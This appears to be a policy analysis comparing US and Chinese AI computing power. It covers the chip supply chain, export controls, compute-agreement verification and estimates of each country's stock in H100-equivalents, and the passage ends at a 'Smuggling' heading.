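# The Projected US–China Balance in AI Computing Power and the Timing of Compute Agreements

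## Background: AI chips, export controls and compute agreements

The United States has far more AI computing power than China, and China still relies on foreign firms for many of its AI chips, much of the memory those chips need and the most advanced machines that make them. People who want the two countries to agree to limit their computing power disagree about when to seek a deal. Supporters of the closing-window argument want one soon, while Western governments can still put pressure on China by withholding things it needs. They argue that this pressure will end once Chinese firms can make everything at home. Supporters of the parity argument expect a deal to be easier to reach when the two countries have roughly equal computing power, because a government that is far behind will not want to lock in its disadvantage and one that is far ahead will see little reason to stop.

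The closing-window argument depends on a forecast of how long China will need foreign suppliers, while the parity argument depends on a forecast of how far China will trail the United States. A country can become less dependent on foreign suppliers while falling further behind its rival, or the reverse.

### From design to data center

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, which splits into many small, independent calculations. A chip that does thousands of these at once finishes the work sooner than an ordinary processor that does a few very quickly. The usual standard of comparison is Nvidia's H100, an American chip from 2022. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI,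 puts the H100's speed at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of the accelerators sold on the open market, while Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers. All four use specialized circuit-design software, which comes mainly from American firms. Huawei is the leading Chinese designer, with its Ascend series. Blablová and Rahman calculated that its best chip in mid-2025, the Ascend 910C, had about a third of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B200.

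A factory then prints the design onto silicon using lithography machines, which project circuit patterns with light. The Dutch firm ASML dominates the lithography market and is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest lines. It has never shipped an EUV machine to China, where factories use the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) kind. China's own lithography firm, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, makes less advanced machines. Factories also need equipment besides lithography machines. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, names the American firms Lam Research and Applied Materials for other process tools and KLA for inspection, along with Japan's Tokyo Electron.

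Taiwan's TSMC makes most logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Its Chinese counterpart is SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's chips. SMIC reached the 7-nanometer generation in 2022 without EUV by using repeated exposures, a method that CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* compares to overlaying several coarse stencils to get one detailed picture. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometer chips worked, against 90% at TSMC. At a 45% yield, a factory must process twice as many wafers as TSMC to get the same number of good dies, so it produces far fewer chips than its equipment would suggest.

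An AI chip's processor die needs fast memory beside it, because its arithmetic units sit idle when data arrives too slowly. Leading accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips with very wide connections to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. China's main hope for a domestic supply is Changxin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes ordinary memory in volume and HBM in small quantities.

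Packaging joins the die and the memory stacks into a single component. TSMC also leads in this step, at least for the most demanding accelerators. China has a large packaging industry, whose biggest firm is JCET, so this step looks less threatening to Chinese planners than the earlier ones.

Finally, the chips go into servers in data centers, where they need electricity, cooling and fast links to one another. The big American buyers are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, and the big Chinese buyers include Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. Software also matters. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, had a twelve-year head start on Huawei's equivalent, CANN, and Blablová and Rahman report that developers often complain of crashes and poor documentation in CANN. ByteDance and Tencent planned to run finished models on Huawei chips and keep their scarcer Nvidia chips for training.

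A chokepoint is a step in this chain with so few suppliers that they can deny others access to it. EUV lithography is the clearest case because it has only one seller. Advanced fabrication and HBM are also chokepoints. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that some experts regard HBM as a key chokepoint for Huawei's Ascend chips. The suppliers are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as well as the United States, so Washington cannot close every chokepoint by restricting only US exporters.

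### Export controls since 2022

American controls on Chinese chipmaking began before the current AI boom. In 2020 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended them to any firm in the world that used American technology to make chips for Huawei. It did this through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US law to foreign-made goods produced with American technology or equipment. Huawei lost its open access to TSMC and turned to SMIC.

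The controls on AI chips as a class date from 7 October 2022. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security set out to restrict China's ability to buy or manufacture certain high-end chips. The rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 along with chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of those chips for China with slower links between chips.

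The United States also needed its allies' cooperation, so it negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to bring their controls on chipmaking machines closer to its own. Both governments put new rules into force in the second half of 2023, but the controls still do not fully match. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reported that proposals to compel the two countries to adopt American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers were still before the Senate in November 2026.

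In October 2023 BIS closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800 to China. Among other changes, it began judging chips by their "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Slower links no longer exempted a chip from the controls, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with much less arithmetic speed but plenty of memory bandwidth.

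Next, on 2 December 2024, BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the whole of China. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* puts this first among the eight major actions in that day's rules. The foreign direct product rule extended the controls to South Korean firms operating in China. BIS also added 140 companies and organizations to its Entity List, which bars firms from shipping controlled goods to listed foreign parties without a license. The Congressional Research Service noted in September 2025 that CXMT was not on the list and could still buy American chipmaking equipment.

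From 2025, the direction of US export controls became less clear. In January, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and capped the computing power that most of them could import. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It also began to require licenses for the H20, then in August approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In July, BIS dropped a license requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. China therefore has leverage too, because it controls supplies that American firms need, and Washington has already given up one export control to regain access to some of them.

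The largest relaxation applied to the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it. On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved chips of this class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions on supply, testing and customers (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Case-by-case review allows sales but does not guarantee them. More powerful chips stayed under the presumption of denial.

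In November 2026 the administration tightened export controls again to restrict remote access, the renting of chips located abroad. A rule in force since 19 November requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and to any data center, wherever located, that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

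Since 2022, the US has mostly tightened its export controls on chipmaking equipment and memory, but it has both tightened and loosened those on finished chips. A forecast of Chinese computing power that assumes "current controls" therefore assumes the policy in force the month it was written.

### What a compute agreement could limit

Under export controls, one country unilaterally denies AI chips to another. A compute agreement would be a mutual, verified limit on AI chips, data centers or the computing power used to train models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, examine how the United States and China could check each other's compliance.

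One advantage of limiting the number of chips is that chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories. Inspectors could visit declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras without any new technology. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory onward is more reliable than searching for secret data centers. They also think export controls help with this, because keeping chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that have to take part.

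Alternatively, the parties could cap the size of data centers. Very large sites use a lot of power and are hard to hide. But developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a cap on each one would do little to limit their combined computing power. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small facilities.

A third possibility is a ceiling on the computing power that goes into any single training run. The quantity is easy to write down:

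training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Governments have already written such thresholds into rules. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, would have controlled the export of certain models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer running 100,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed would pass that threshold in about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, it would take a little over nine months. A ceiling on training runs would let both countries keep their chips and use them for other work, but inspectors would have to know what the chips were being used for as well as where they were. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult to verify. The ceiling would also become less effective over time, because better algorithms let developers get more capability out of the same number of operations each year.

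The United States and China have no compute agreement. They have talked about AI risks, but nothing they have agreed to limits chips, data centers or training runs. In September 2026, the two presidents agreed to open a line of communication on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

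### Stock, flow, parity and self-sufficiency

A country's compute stock is all the AI computing power it has in service on a given date. Analysts usually express it in H100-equivalents, which are multiples of the H100's peak arithmetic speed. Its compute flow is the computing power it adds in a year through production, purchase or smuggling. This year's stock is last year's stock plus the flow, minus the computing power lost when chips wore out or went out of use.

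A limit on chips could mean that both countries stop adding chips or that both accept the same ceiling on their total stocks. Stopping now would leave the American lead roughly where it is, while a shared ceiling might require the United States to switch chips off as China went on building.

The stock ratio is the American stock divided by the Chinese stock, and parity means a ratio close to one. China may not need parity to compete. *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals are the wrong thing to watch, because China could gather enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to match the largest American training runs even if the country as a whole remained far behind. The paper expects this strategy to fail in the long run if one frontier model comes to need millions of chips.

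Self-sufficiency means that China can meet its own demand for AI chips without foreign chips, components or machines. China could meet this definition whatever the size of the American stock.

An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Country A starts with 100 units of computing power and Country B with 20, and neither retires any chips. In the first year A adds 100 units and B adds 10, of which B buys 8 abroad. Both then raise their yearly additions at the same pace, and in the fifth year A adds 300 and B adds 30. By then B makes all 30 at home, with its own memory and machines.

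| | At the start | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of Country A | 100 | 1,100 |
| Stock of Country B | 20 | 120 |
| Stock ratio | 5 | 9.2 |
| Share of B's new chips bought abroad | 80% (first year) | 0% (fifth year) |

Country B has become self-sufficient and has six times the computing power it began with, but the ratio of A's computing power to B's has nearly doubled. This is because A adds ten units for every one that B adds, and the ratio of their totals moves toward the ratio of their additions, whatever it was at the start. B would gain on A only if A added less than five times as much as B.

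Conversely, a country could import chips fast enough to catch up with its rival and still have its supply cut off the following week.

Country B's path is the difficult case in the dispute over timing. In the fifth year, an advocate of the closing-window argument would say that the chance for an agreement had passed, while an advocate of the parity argument would say that the time for one had not yet come and was further off than before.

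## How the two national stocks are counted, and their size in 2026

Nobody has a full inventory of American or Chinese AI chips, so analysts estimate the two stocks from company accounts, customs records, satellite images and, for China, official announcements. Most estimate that the United States has between five and eleven times as much AI compute as China. The estimates vary partly because data is missing and partly because analysts count different things.

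### The H100-equivalent

To express chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the public database Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses this formula:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed)

An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, twice its speed on 16-bit ones. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch chose 8-bit arithmetic because it believes developers now widely use it to run models and the major laboratories also use it for training. The choice usually makes little difference, because most chips double their speed when the numbers are half as long, so their speed relative to the H100 stays the same.

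The formula relies on the manufacturer's specifications. It does not account for how fast a chip fetches data from memory or exchanges data with other chips, how good its software is, or how many hours a day it runs, so an uninstalled chip counts as much as one in use.

The biggest distortion in China's count comes from memory. The H20 is slow at arithmetic, but its memory bandwidth makes it well suited to inference, the running of finished models. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, calls the H20 arguably better than the H100 for inference. Yet it counts as only 0.15 H100e. By Zakaria's figures, China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which add 224,000 H100e to its stock. If each counted as one H100, China's legal purchases of foreign chips would total 1.7 million H100e instead of 0.46 million.

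The unit can also understate American gains. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an index of inference performance that includes memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Most new chips go to American data centers, so the United States probably got most of that extra capacity.

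Huawei's chips also count at their full rated speed, even though their software is weaker. Partly because of that weakness, Blablová and Rahman expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, and to face higher costs when they had to use Chinese ones.

### Location, ownership and use

If a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in an American cloud provider's Malaysian data center, those chips count toward Malaysia's stock by location, the United States' by ownership, and China's by use.

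Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent the vast majority of their computing power, hold very little in this count. Its Chinese category covers chips that Epoch infers went to companies based in the People's Republic, but excludes smuggled chips. Epoch found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of those chips are outside the United States.

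*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counts computing power by where the machines are located. It found about 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China, but notes that many of these machines serve remote customers. Any count of known machines also depends on what their owners disclose. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch's data on large clusters and treated the Chinese entries as lower bounds because coverage is limited and Chinese data are opaque.

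Under a compute agreement, the location of chips matters most to inspectors, because they can visit only the chips inside a country. Counting the chips Chinese developers use, wherever they are, gives a better measure of what those developers can do this year. But rented chips also make China more dependent on others, because a foreign owner or government can cut off access, as the US rule of November 2026 is meant to do.

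### The American stock

Estimates of the American stock start from a world total. Nvidia reports its revenue but only occasionally its chip shipments. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, Epoch splits the revenue of Nvidia and AMD among their products and converts it into chip counts using estimated average prices. For Google's TPUs, it starts from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them, and estimates the price of a chip from the cost of its parts plus Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium chips, it works mainly from the size of the data centers that house them.

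Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures. Most of its 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Huawei is the only Chinese designer in the database, so the world total omits chips from smaller Chinese firms. Epoch does not subtract retired chips, because the total grows so fast that older chips make up a small part of it.

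In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported Epoch's first world total. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier.

Not all of those chips were running. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. If three months was typical, about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025. A six-month delay would reduce that to about 12 million.

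Epoch AI divides the total between countries using customs records of chips crossing borders and data on domestic production. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Applying those shares to the total of 20 million H100e gives about 14.4 million for the United States and 2 million for China at the end of 2025.

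If world compute has kept growing 2.6 times a year, it reached about 41 million H100e at the end of September 2026 and will reach 52 million at the end of December. If the American share has also stayed at 72%, the United States had about 30 million H100e at the end of September and will have about 37 million at the end of December.

These figures are extrapolations, and growth may have changed during the year. Epoch AI sees some signs that quarterly additions are slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which had not yet appeared in Nvidia's sales figures for the quarter ending in July. Google's suppliers showed no such lull. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100e, about as much computing power as all of China had at the end of 2025, based on Epoch's national shares.

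### Counting China's chips

In a supply-side estimate for ChinaTalk, Zakaria added up the chips China had bought legally, smuggled in, made at home or rented abroad, and arrived at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

Legal purchases are the best-documented part. Using Epoch's sales data, he listed each model that Nvidia and AMD could sell to China before the next round of export controls stopped them:

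| Chip | Number bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 197,789 | 62,363 |
| AMD MI250X | about 3,000 | 582 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,077 | 38,175 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,423 | 116,423 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,523 |
| Total | about 1.97 million | about 463,000 |

The total is stated more precisely than the data allow. Zakaria gives a range of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, which is wide mainly because Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide and analysts have to guess how many went to China. Nvidia made most of the later models only for the Chinese market, so their counts are more certain. He left out Chinese orders for the H200 because they were unconfirmed.

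He then added about 450,000 H100e of smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025. That leaves roughly 1.9 million H100e, or two-thirds of his total, for chips made in China and chips rented abroad. Because his total includes chips rented abroad, it measures what Chinese organizations can use. It should be larger than a count of chips on Chinese soil, and it is larger than Epoch's 2 million. He names remote access and smuggling as the main reasons his range is so wide.

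### Counting China's workloads

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino estimated how many chips China would need for the AI work it does, and also got 2.8 million H100e. He and Zakaria worked separately and compared their numbers only when both had finished.

Corvino began with inference, estimating that Chinese AI services keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. The largest item is business use of AI models, at about 50,000. He started that estimate from OpenAI's disclosure that around 200 organizations each used more than a trillion tokens a year (tokens are the small pieces of text that models process) and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. At those minimums, the total is 290 trillion tokens. Processing them at 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour takes about 41,000 H100e running all year. After adding other American suppliers, he put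 Chinese business demand at 40% of the American level.

Corvino estimates that 300 million casual users, each sending a few short queries a day, need only about 1,000 H100e in total. He is least sure of the 45,000 H100e he allowed for surveillance, military and industrial systems, because there is little public information about them.

Chips that serve users are idle some of the time, because demand falls at night and operators keep spare capacity for peaks. Corvino assumed they are in use 55% of the time and divided 237,000 by 0.55 to get 431,000 H100e.

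For training, he started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and raised that figure by half, because he suspects Chinese laboratories of underreporting. He then estimated the yearly training runs of five large laboratories, ten medium-sized ones and five state or military-adjacent users, with allowances for experiments and other kinds of model. This came to 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip that works four months a year at 80% utilization supplies 2,336 hours, so China would need about 128,000 such chips.

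Inference and training together require about 558,000 H100e. Corvino's last step was to assume that this is only 20% of the fleet, with the rest in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The estimate depends mostly on that assumption. The fleet would be 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Corvino took the 10–30% range from conversations and common estimates, and he asks for more research on it.

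He also seems to have allowed for some of the idleness twice. He describes the 20% as the share of all the chips China has bought that are in use at a given moment. By his own figures, about 280,000 H100e are in use at a typical moment (237,000 on inference, plus a third of the training chips), and dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million. But he divided 558,000, which already includes idle chips. His answer holds only if the 20% refers to chips assigned to working clusters, whether or not they are busy.

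The match between the two ChinaTalk estimates is weak evidence that either is right. Corvino himself says both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The supply-side figure is more useful because outsiders can check at least some of its parts.

### China's official total

The Chinese government publishes a figure for "intelligent computing power", meaning computing power for AI. It stood at 2,592 exaFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to udn's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026). One exaFLOPS is a quintillion (10¹⁸) operations a second. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion gives:

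2,592 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.6 million H100e

If it refers to 8-bit operations, the answer is half that, or 1.3 million.

The udn report does not state the precision of the September figure, but earlier announcements do. Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, labeled the National Data Administration's total for the end of 2025, 1,590 exaFLOPS, as FP16 (16-bit). Xinhua (2026) gave the same label to the industry ministry's total for the end of June, 2,185 exaFLOPS. The total for the end of March was 1,882 exaFLOPS, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). Between December and September the total rose by 16% to 19% each quarter. A switch to 8-bit counting would have roughly doubled it, so the September figure is very probably 16-bit too.

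The label matters because Chinese authorities have not always used the same precision. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes an older national target of 300 exaFLOPS for 2025, measured in 32-bit operations. Comparisons with the Top500 list of supercomputers cause more confusion because the list ranks machines on 64-bit arithmetic. When the ministry announced the March figure, the South China Morning Post calculated that it was more than 6,000 times the Chinese total on the list (Chen, *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍*). Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who helps compile the Top500, noted that AI performance figures run higher than those for general computing and that China no longer submits details of its most advanced machines.

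Even with the precision settled, the official total is only approximate. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that another state body, the National Institute of Data Development, put capacity at the end of June at 2,400 exaFLOPS, 10% above the ministry's figure. The 146% annual rise also implies that the official total was about 1,050 exaFLOPS in September 2025, so it must have grown by half in the next three months, much faster than in any quarter since. Operators may have installed many machines at the end of 2025, or officials may have begun to count more of the existing ones.

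In a separate series reported by Global Times, the research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur forecast 2,576.5 exaFLOPS for 2026. The ministry's September total was already slightly higher.

The official total for the end of 2025 converts to 1.6 million H100e, compared with 2 million based on Epoch's shares. These figures are fairly close for such different methods. The official figure for March 2026 converts to 1.9 million, about 0.9 million less than ChinaTalk's estimates the following month. Chips rented abroad could account for much of the difference, because ChinaTalk includes them and a total for facilities in China would not.

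### Horinger and Colossus 2

A national total does not show how much computing power a country can put into one project. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives some idea of how much China can. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it holds 81,000 H100e, draws 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion.

Epoch followed the construction on satellite images. It judged a building to be working when the structure was complete and the fans on its cooling towers were turning. It then estimated the power from the cooling equipment and the compute from the chips probably installed. One building was running by June 2025, with 19,000 H100e. A second brought the total to 41,000 in May 2026, and a third brought it to 81,000 in August. Epoch expects the total to reach 104,000 by the end of December and 141,000 in early 2028.

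Horinger has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, so Colossus 2 must hold about 1.2 million H100e. According to Epoch AI, the first data center to reach Horinger's present size was a Google site with 80,000 H100e, in August 2024. By this comparison, Huawei was about two years behind.

China could in principle close much of this gap by concentrating the chips it already has. Colossus 2 equals about 44% of China's official total for September 2026, and Horinger holds only 3% of that total. But China's chips are scattered and of many different types. Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году* counts 52 Chinese sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each. Corvino adds that Chinese laboratories need their best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells (Nvidia's generation after the H100),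 for training, so China could have ample compute for inference but too little for training. This limits the concentration strategy that CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes.

Larger Chinese sites may follow. Global Times reports that the energy company Envision opened a data center in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, in August 2026, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. If all of that electricity went to computing at Horinger's efficiency, it would support about 950,000 H100e, though planned power capacity does not mean the chips are available.

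American computing power is also divided among many uses. Epoch estimates that the five best-supplied AI developers together used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to other cloud customers and to systems that choose which ads or posts to show users. Even so, OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100e, slightly more than the official total for all of China then.

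### Why estimates of China's share differ

Estimates of China's share of world AI compute range from about 6% to 15%, depending on what they include and when.

Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. Without them, China's share falls from 10% to just under 7%. Chips rented abroad raise China's share when analysts count compute by who uses it, as ChinaTalk does, but not when they count only chips in China.

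Some comparisons measure electrical power instead of arithmetic speed, which favors the country with the less efficient chips. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e. OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. Compared with OpenAI's fleet, a fleet of Huawei chips would therefore look almost twice as large in megawatts as in H100e.

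Mismatched dates can cause errors of a similar size, because the world total grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, or about 60% every six months. ChinaTalk compared its estimate of 2.8 million H100e for China with Epoch's world total of 20 million for the end of 2025, which makes China's share 14%. The world total had probably reached about 26 million by April 2026, which would make the share 11%.

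The official Chinese total gives the lowest share, 6% of the estimated world total in September 2026. A 10% share would have been about 4 million H100e. Smuggled chips that owners do not declare could explain part of the gap. So could timing, since Epoch counts chips on delivery and Chinese officials may count them only after installation. China's share of new chips may also have fallen in 2026, which would only slowly change an average that goes back to 2022.

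### Estimates and stock ratios

In the table below, the ratios for ChinaTalk and the official totals use an American stock equal to 72% of Epoch's world total. That puts the American stock at 14.4 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 19 million in April 2026 and about 30 million in September 2026. The last two figures are extrapolations.

| Source | Date | Coverage | Value | US–China stock ratio |
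|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Early 2025 | Known AI supercomputers, by location | US 75%, China 15% | 5 |
| Epoch AI, chip sales | End of 2025 | Chips sold worldwide by five designers | 20 million H100e | – |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | 2022 to 2026 | Chips by location, including Chinese output | US 72%, China about 10% | 7 |
| Gao, official total | End of 2025 | AI computing power in China, 16-bit | 1,590 exaFLOPS (1.6 million H100e) | 9 |
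| ChinaTalk, supply side | April 2026 | Chips in China and chips rented abroad | 2.8 million H100e (1.8–4.8 million) | 7 (4–11) |
| ChinaTalk, demand side | April 2026 | Chips needed for China's AI workloads | 2.8 million H100e (1.9–5.6 million) | 7 (3–10) |
| udn, official total | End of September 2026 | AI computing power in China, probably 16-bit | 2,592 exaFLOPS (2.6 million H100e) | 11 |

The ratio of 11 is probably too high, because it compares delivered American chips with Chinese capacity that may already be in service. If American chips take three to six months to install, the ratio falls to between 7 and 9. A ratio near 3 requires Corvino's most extreme assumption, that only a tenth of China's fleet is in working clusters.

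These figures show no clear movement toward parity. Comparing Epoch's sales data with the official Chinese total gives a ratio of about 11 for September 2025, 9 for December 2025 and 11 for September 2026. The dip coincides with the unusual jump in China's figures at the end of 2025. Over the year, the official total grew about 2.5 times and world compute about 2.6 times, so China remained roughly as far behind despite adding a great deal of computing power.

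## Chips that China imports, smuggles or rents abroad

Most of the computing power that Chinese developers use still comes from foreign chips. ChinaTalk counted 2.8 million H100e in April 2026, of which more than a third was rented abroad and another third was either bought legally or smuggled. Beijing has done more than Washington to limit legal imports. Washington and Nvidia do most of the policing against smuggling, and until late 2026 the US government did little to stop Chinese developers from renting chips abroad.

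### Legal imports

Nvidia sold China almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Washington began to require licenses for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Those chips amount to about 220,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), so Chinese buyers paid roughly $80,000 per H100e. An H100 costs around $25,000, judging by the smuggling cases that Epoch lists. Buyers were evidently paying for the H20's memory more than for its computing power. When Washington relented that summer, Beijing restricted imports of the H20.

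Much the same happened with the H200, which matters more because each one counts as a full H100e. American officials had come to think that selling it could slow China's push for independence without giving up the US lead, according to *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* from Tom's Hardware.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions in the January 2026 rule. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers for domestic use, and they could not use production capacity that those customers needed. Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening. Independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, so H200s made in Taiwan went to America first and incurred a 25% tariff.

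Beijing's position shifted several times. In January it agreed to let in several hundred thousand H200s, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. By May the US had cleared ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips, or 750,000 in total if that limit applied to each company. But Nvidia had not delivered any, because the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Chinese officials reportedly worried that chips passing through US territory might arrive with hidden vulnerabilities. They also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips.

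Some H200s reached China later in the year. By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carried Reuters' reporting. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. The business was small by then, bringing in $2.4 billion in the quarter ending in October, or about 2% of the company's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

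At $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 100,000 H200s. That fits reports of several buyers with 10,000 each, although the sales figure may include other chips. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would cost about $15 billion at the same price, so most of them cannot be part of that quarter's sales.

These events are a good test of a forecast that Erich Grunewald published early in 2026. Grunewald had co-written an estimate of chip smuggling for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He expected China to acquire computing power equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s during the year, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. A B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers, so his central figure comes to about 740,000 H100e. He thought about 60% of this computing power would come from legal H200s, or some 440,000 chips. Huawei's Ascends would provide about 25%,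 and the rest would come from smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally outside China.

If about 100,000 H200s reached Chinese buyers, that was less than a quarter of what he expected. But this shortfall depended on a single import decision by Beijing. If the government had also let in the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, the total would have been well above his forecast.

His forecast of the total was more accurate than his breakdown of it. China's official computing total rose by about a million H100e between December 2025 and September 2026, which is already above his central figure for the whole year but within his range. Some of that increase may come from chips that arrived earlier and went into service in 2026. Chinese chips seem to have supplied much of the computing power he expected from H200s. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) projected that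 they would take nearly 90% of China's high-end market that year. Market share is not the same as share of computing power, but that difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 25% and 90%.

Zakaria's count for ChinaTalk leaves out the legal trade in weaker chips. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. They have ordered more than 6 million of a newer model, at least twice as many as Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027. The cards bought so far are mostly useful for simpler work such as prefill, when a model processes a request before answering it.

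### Smuggling

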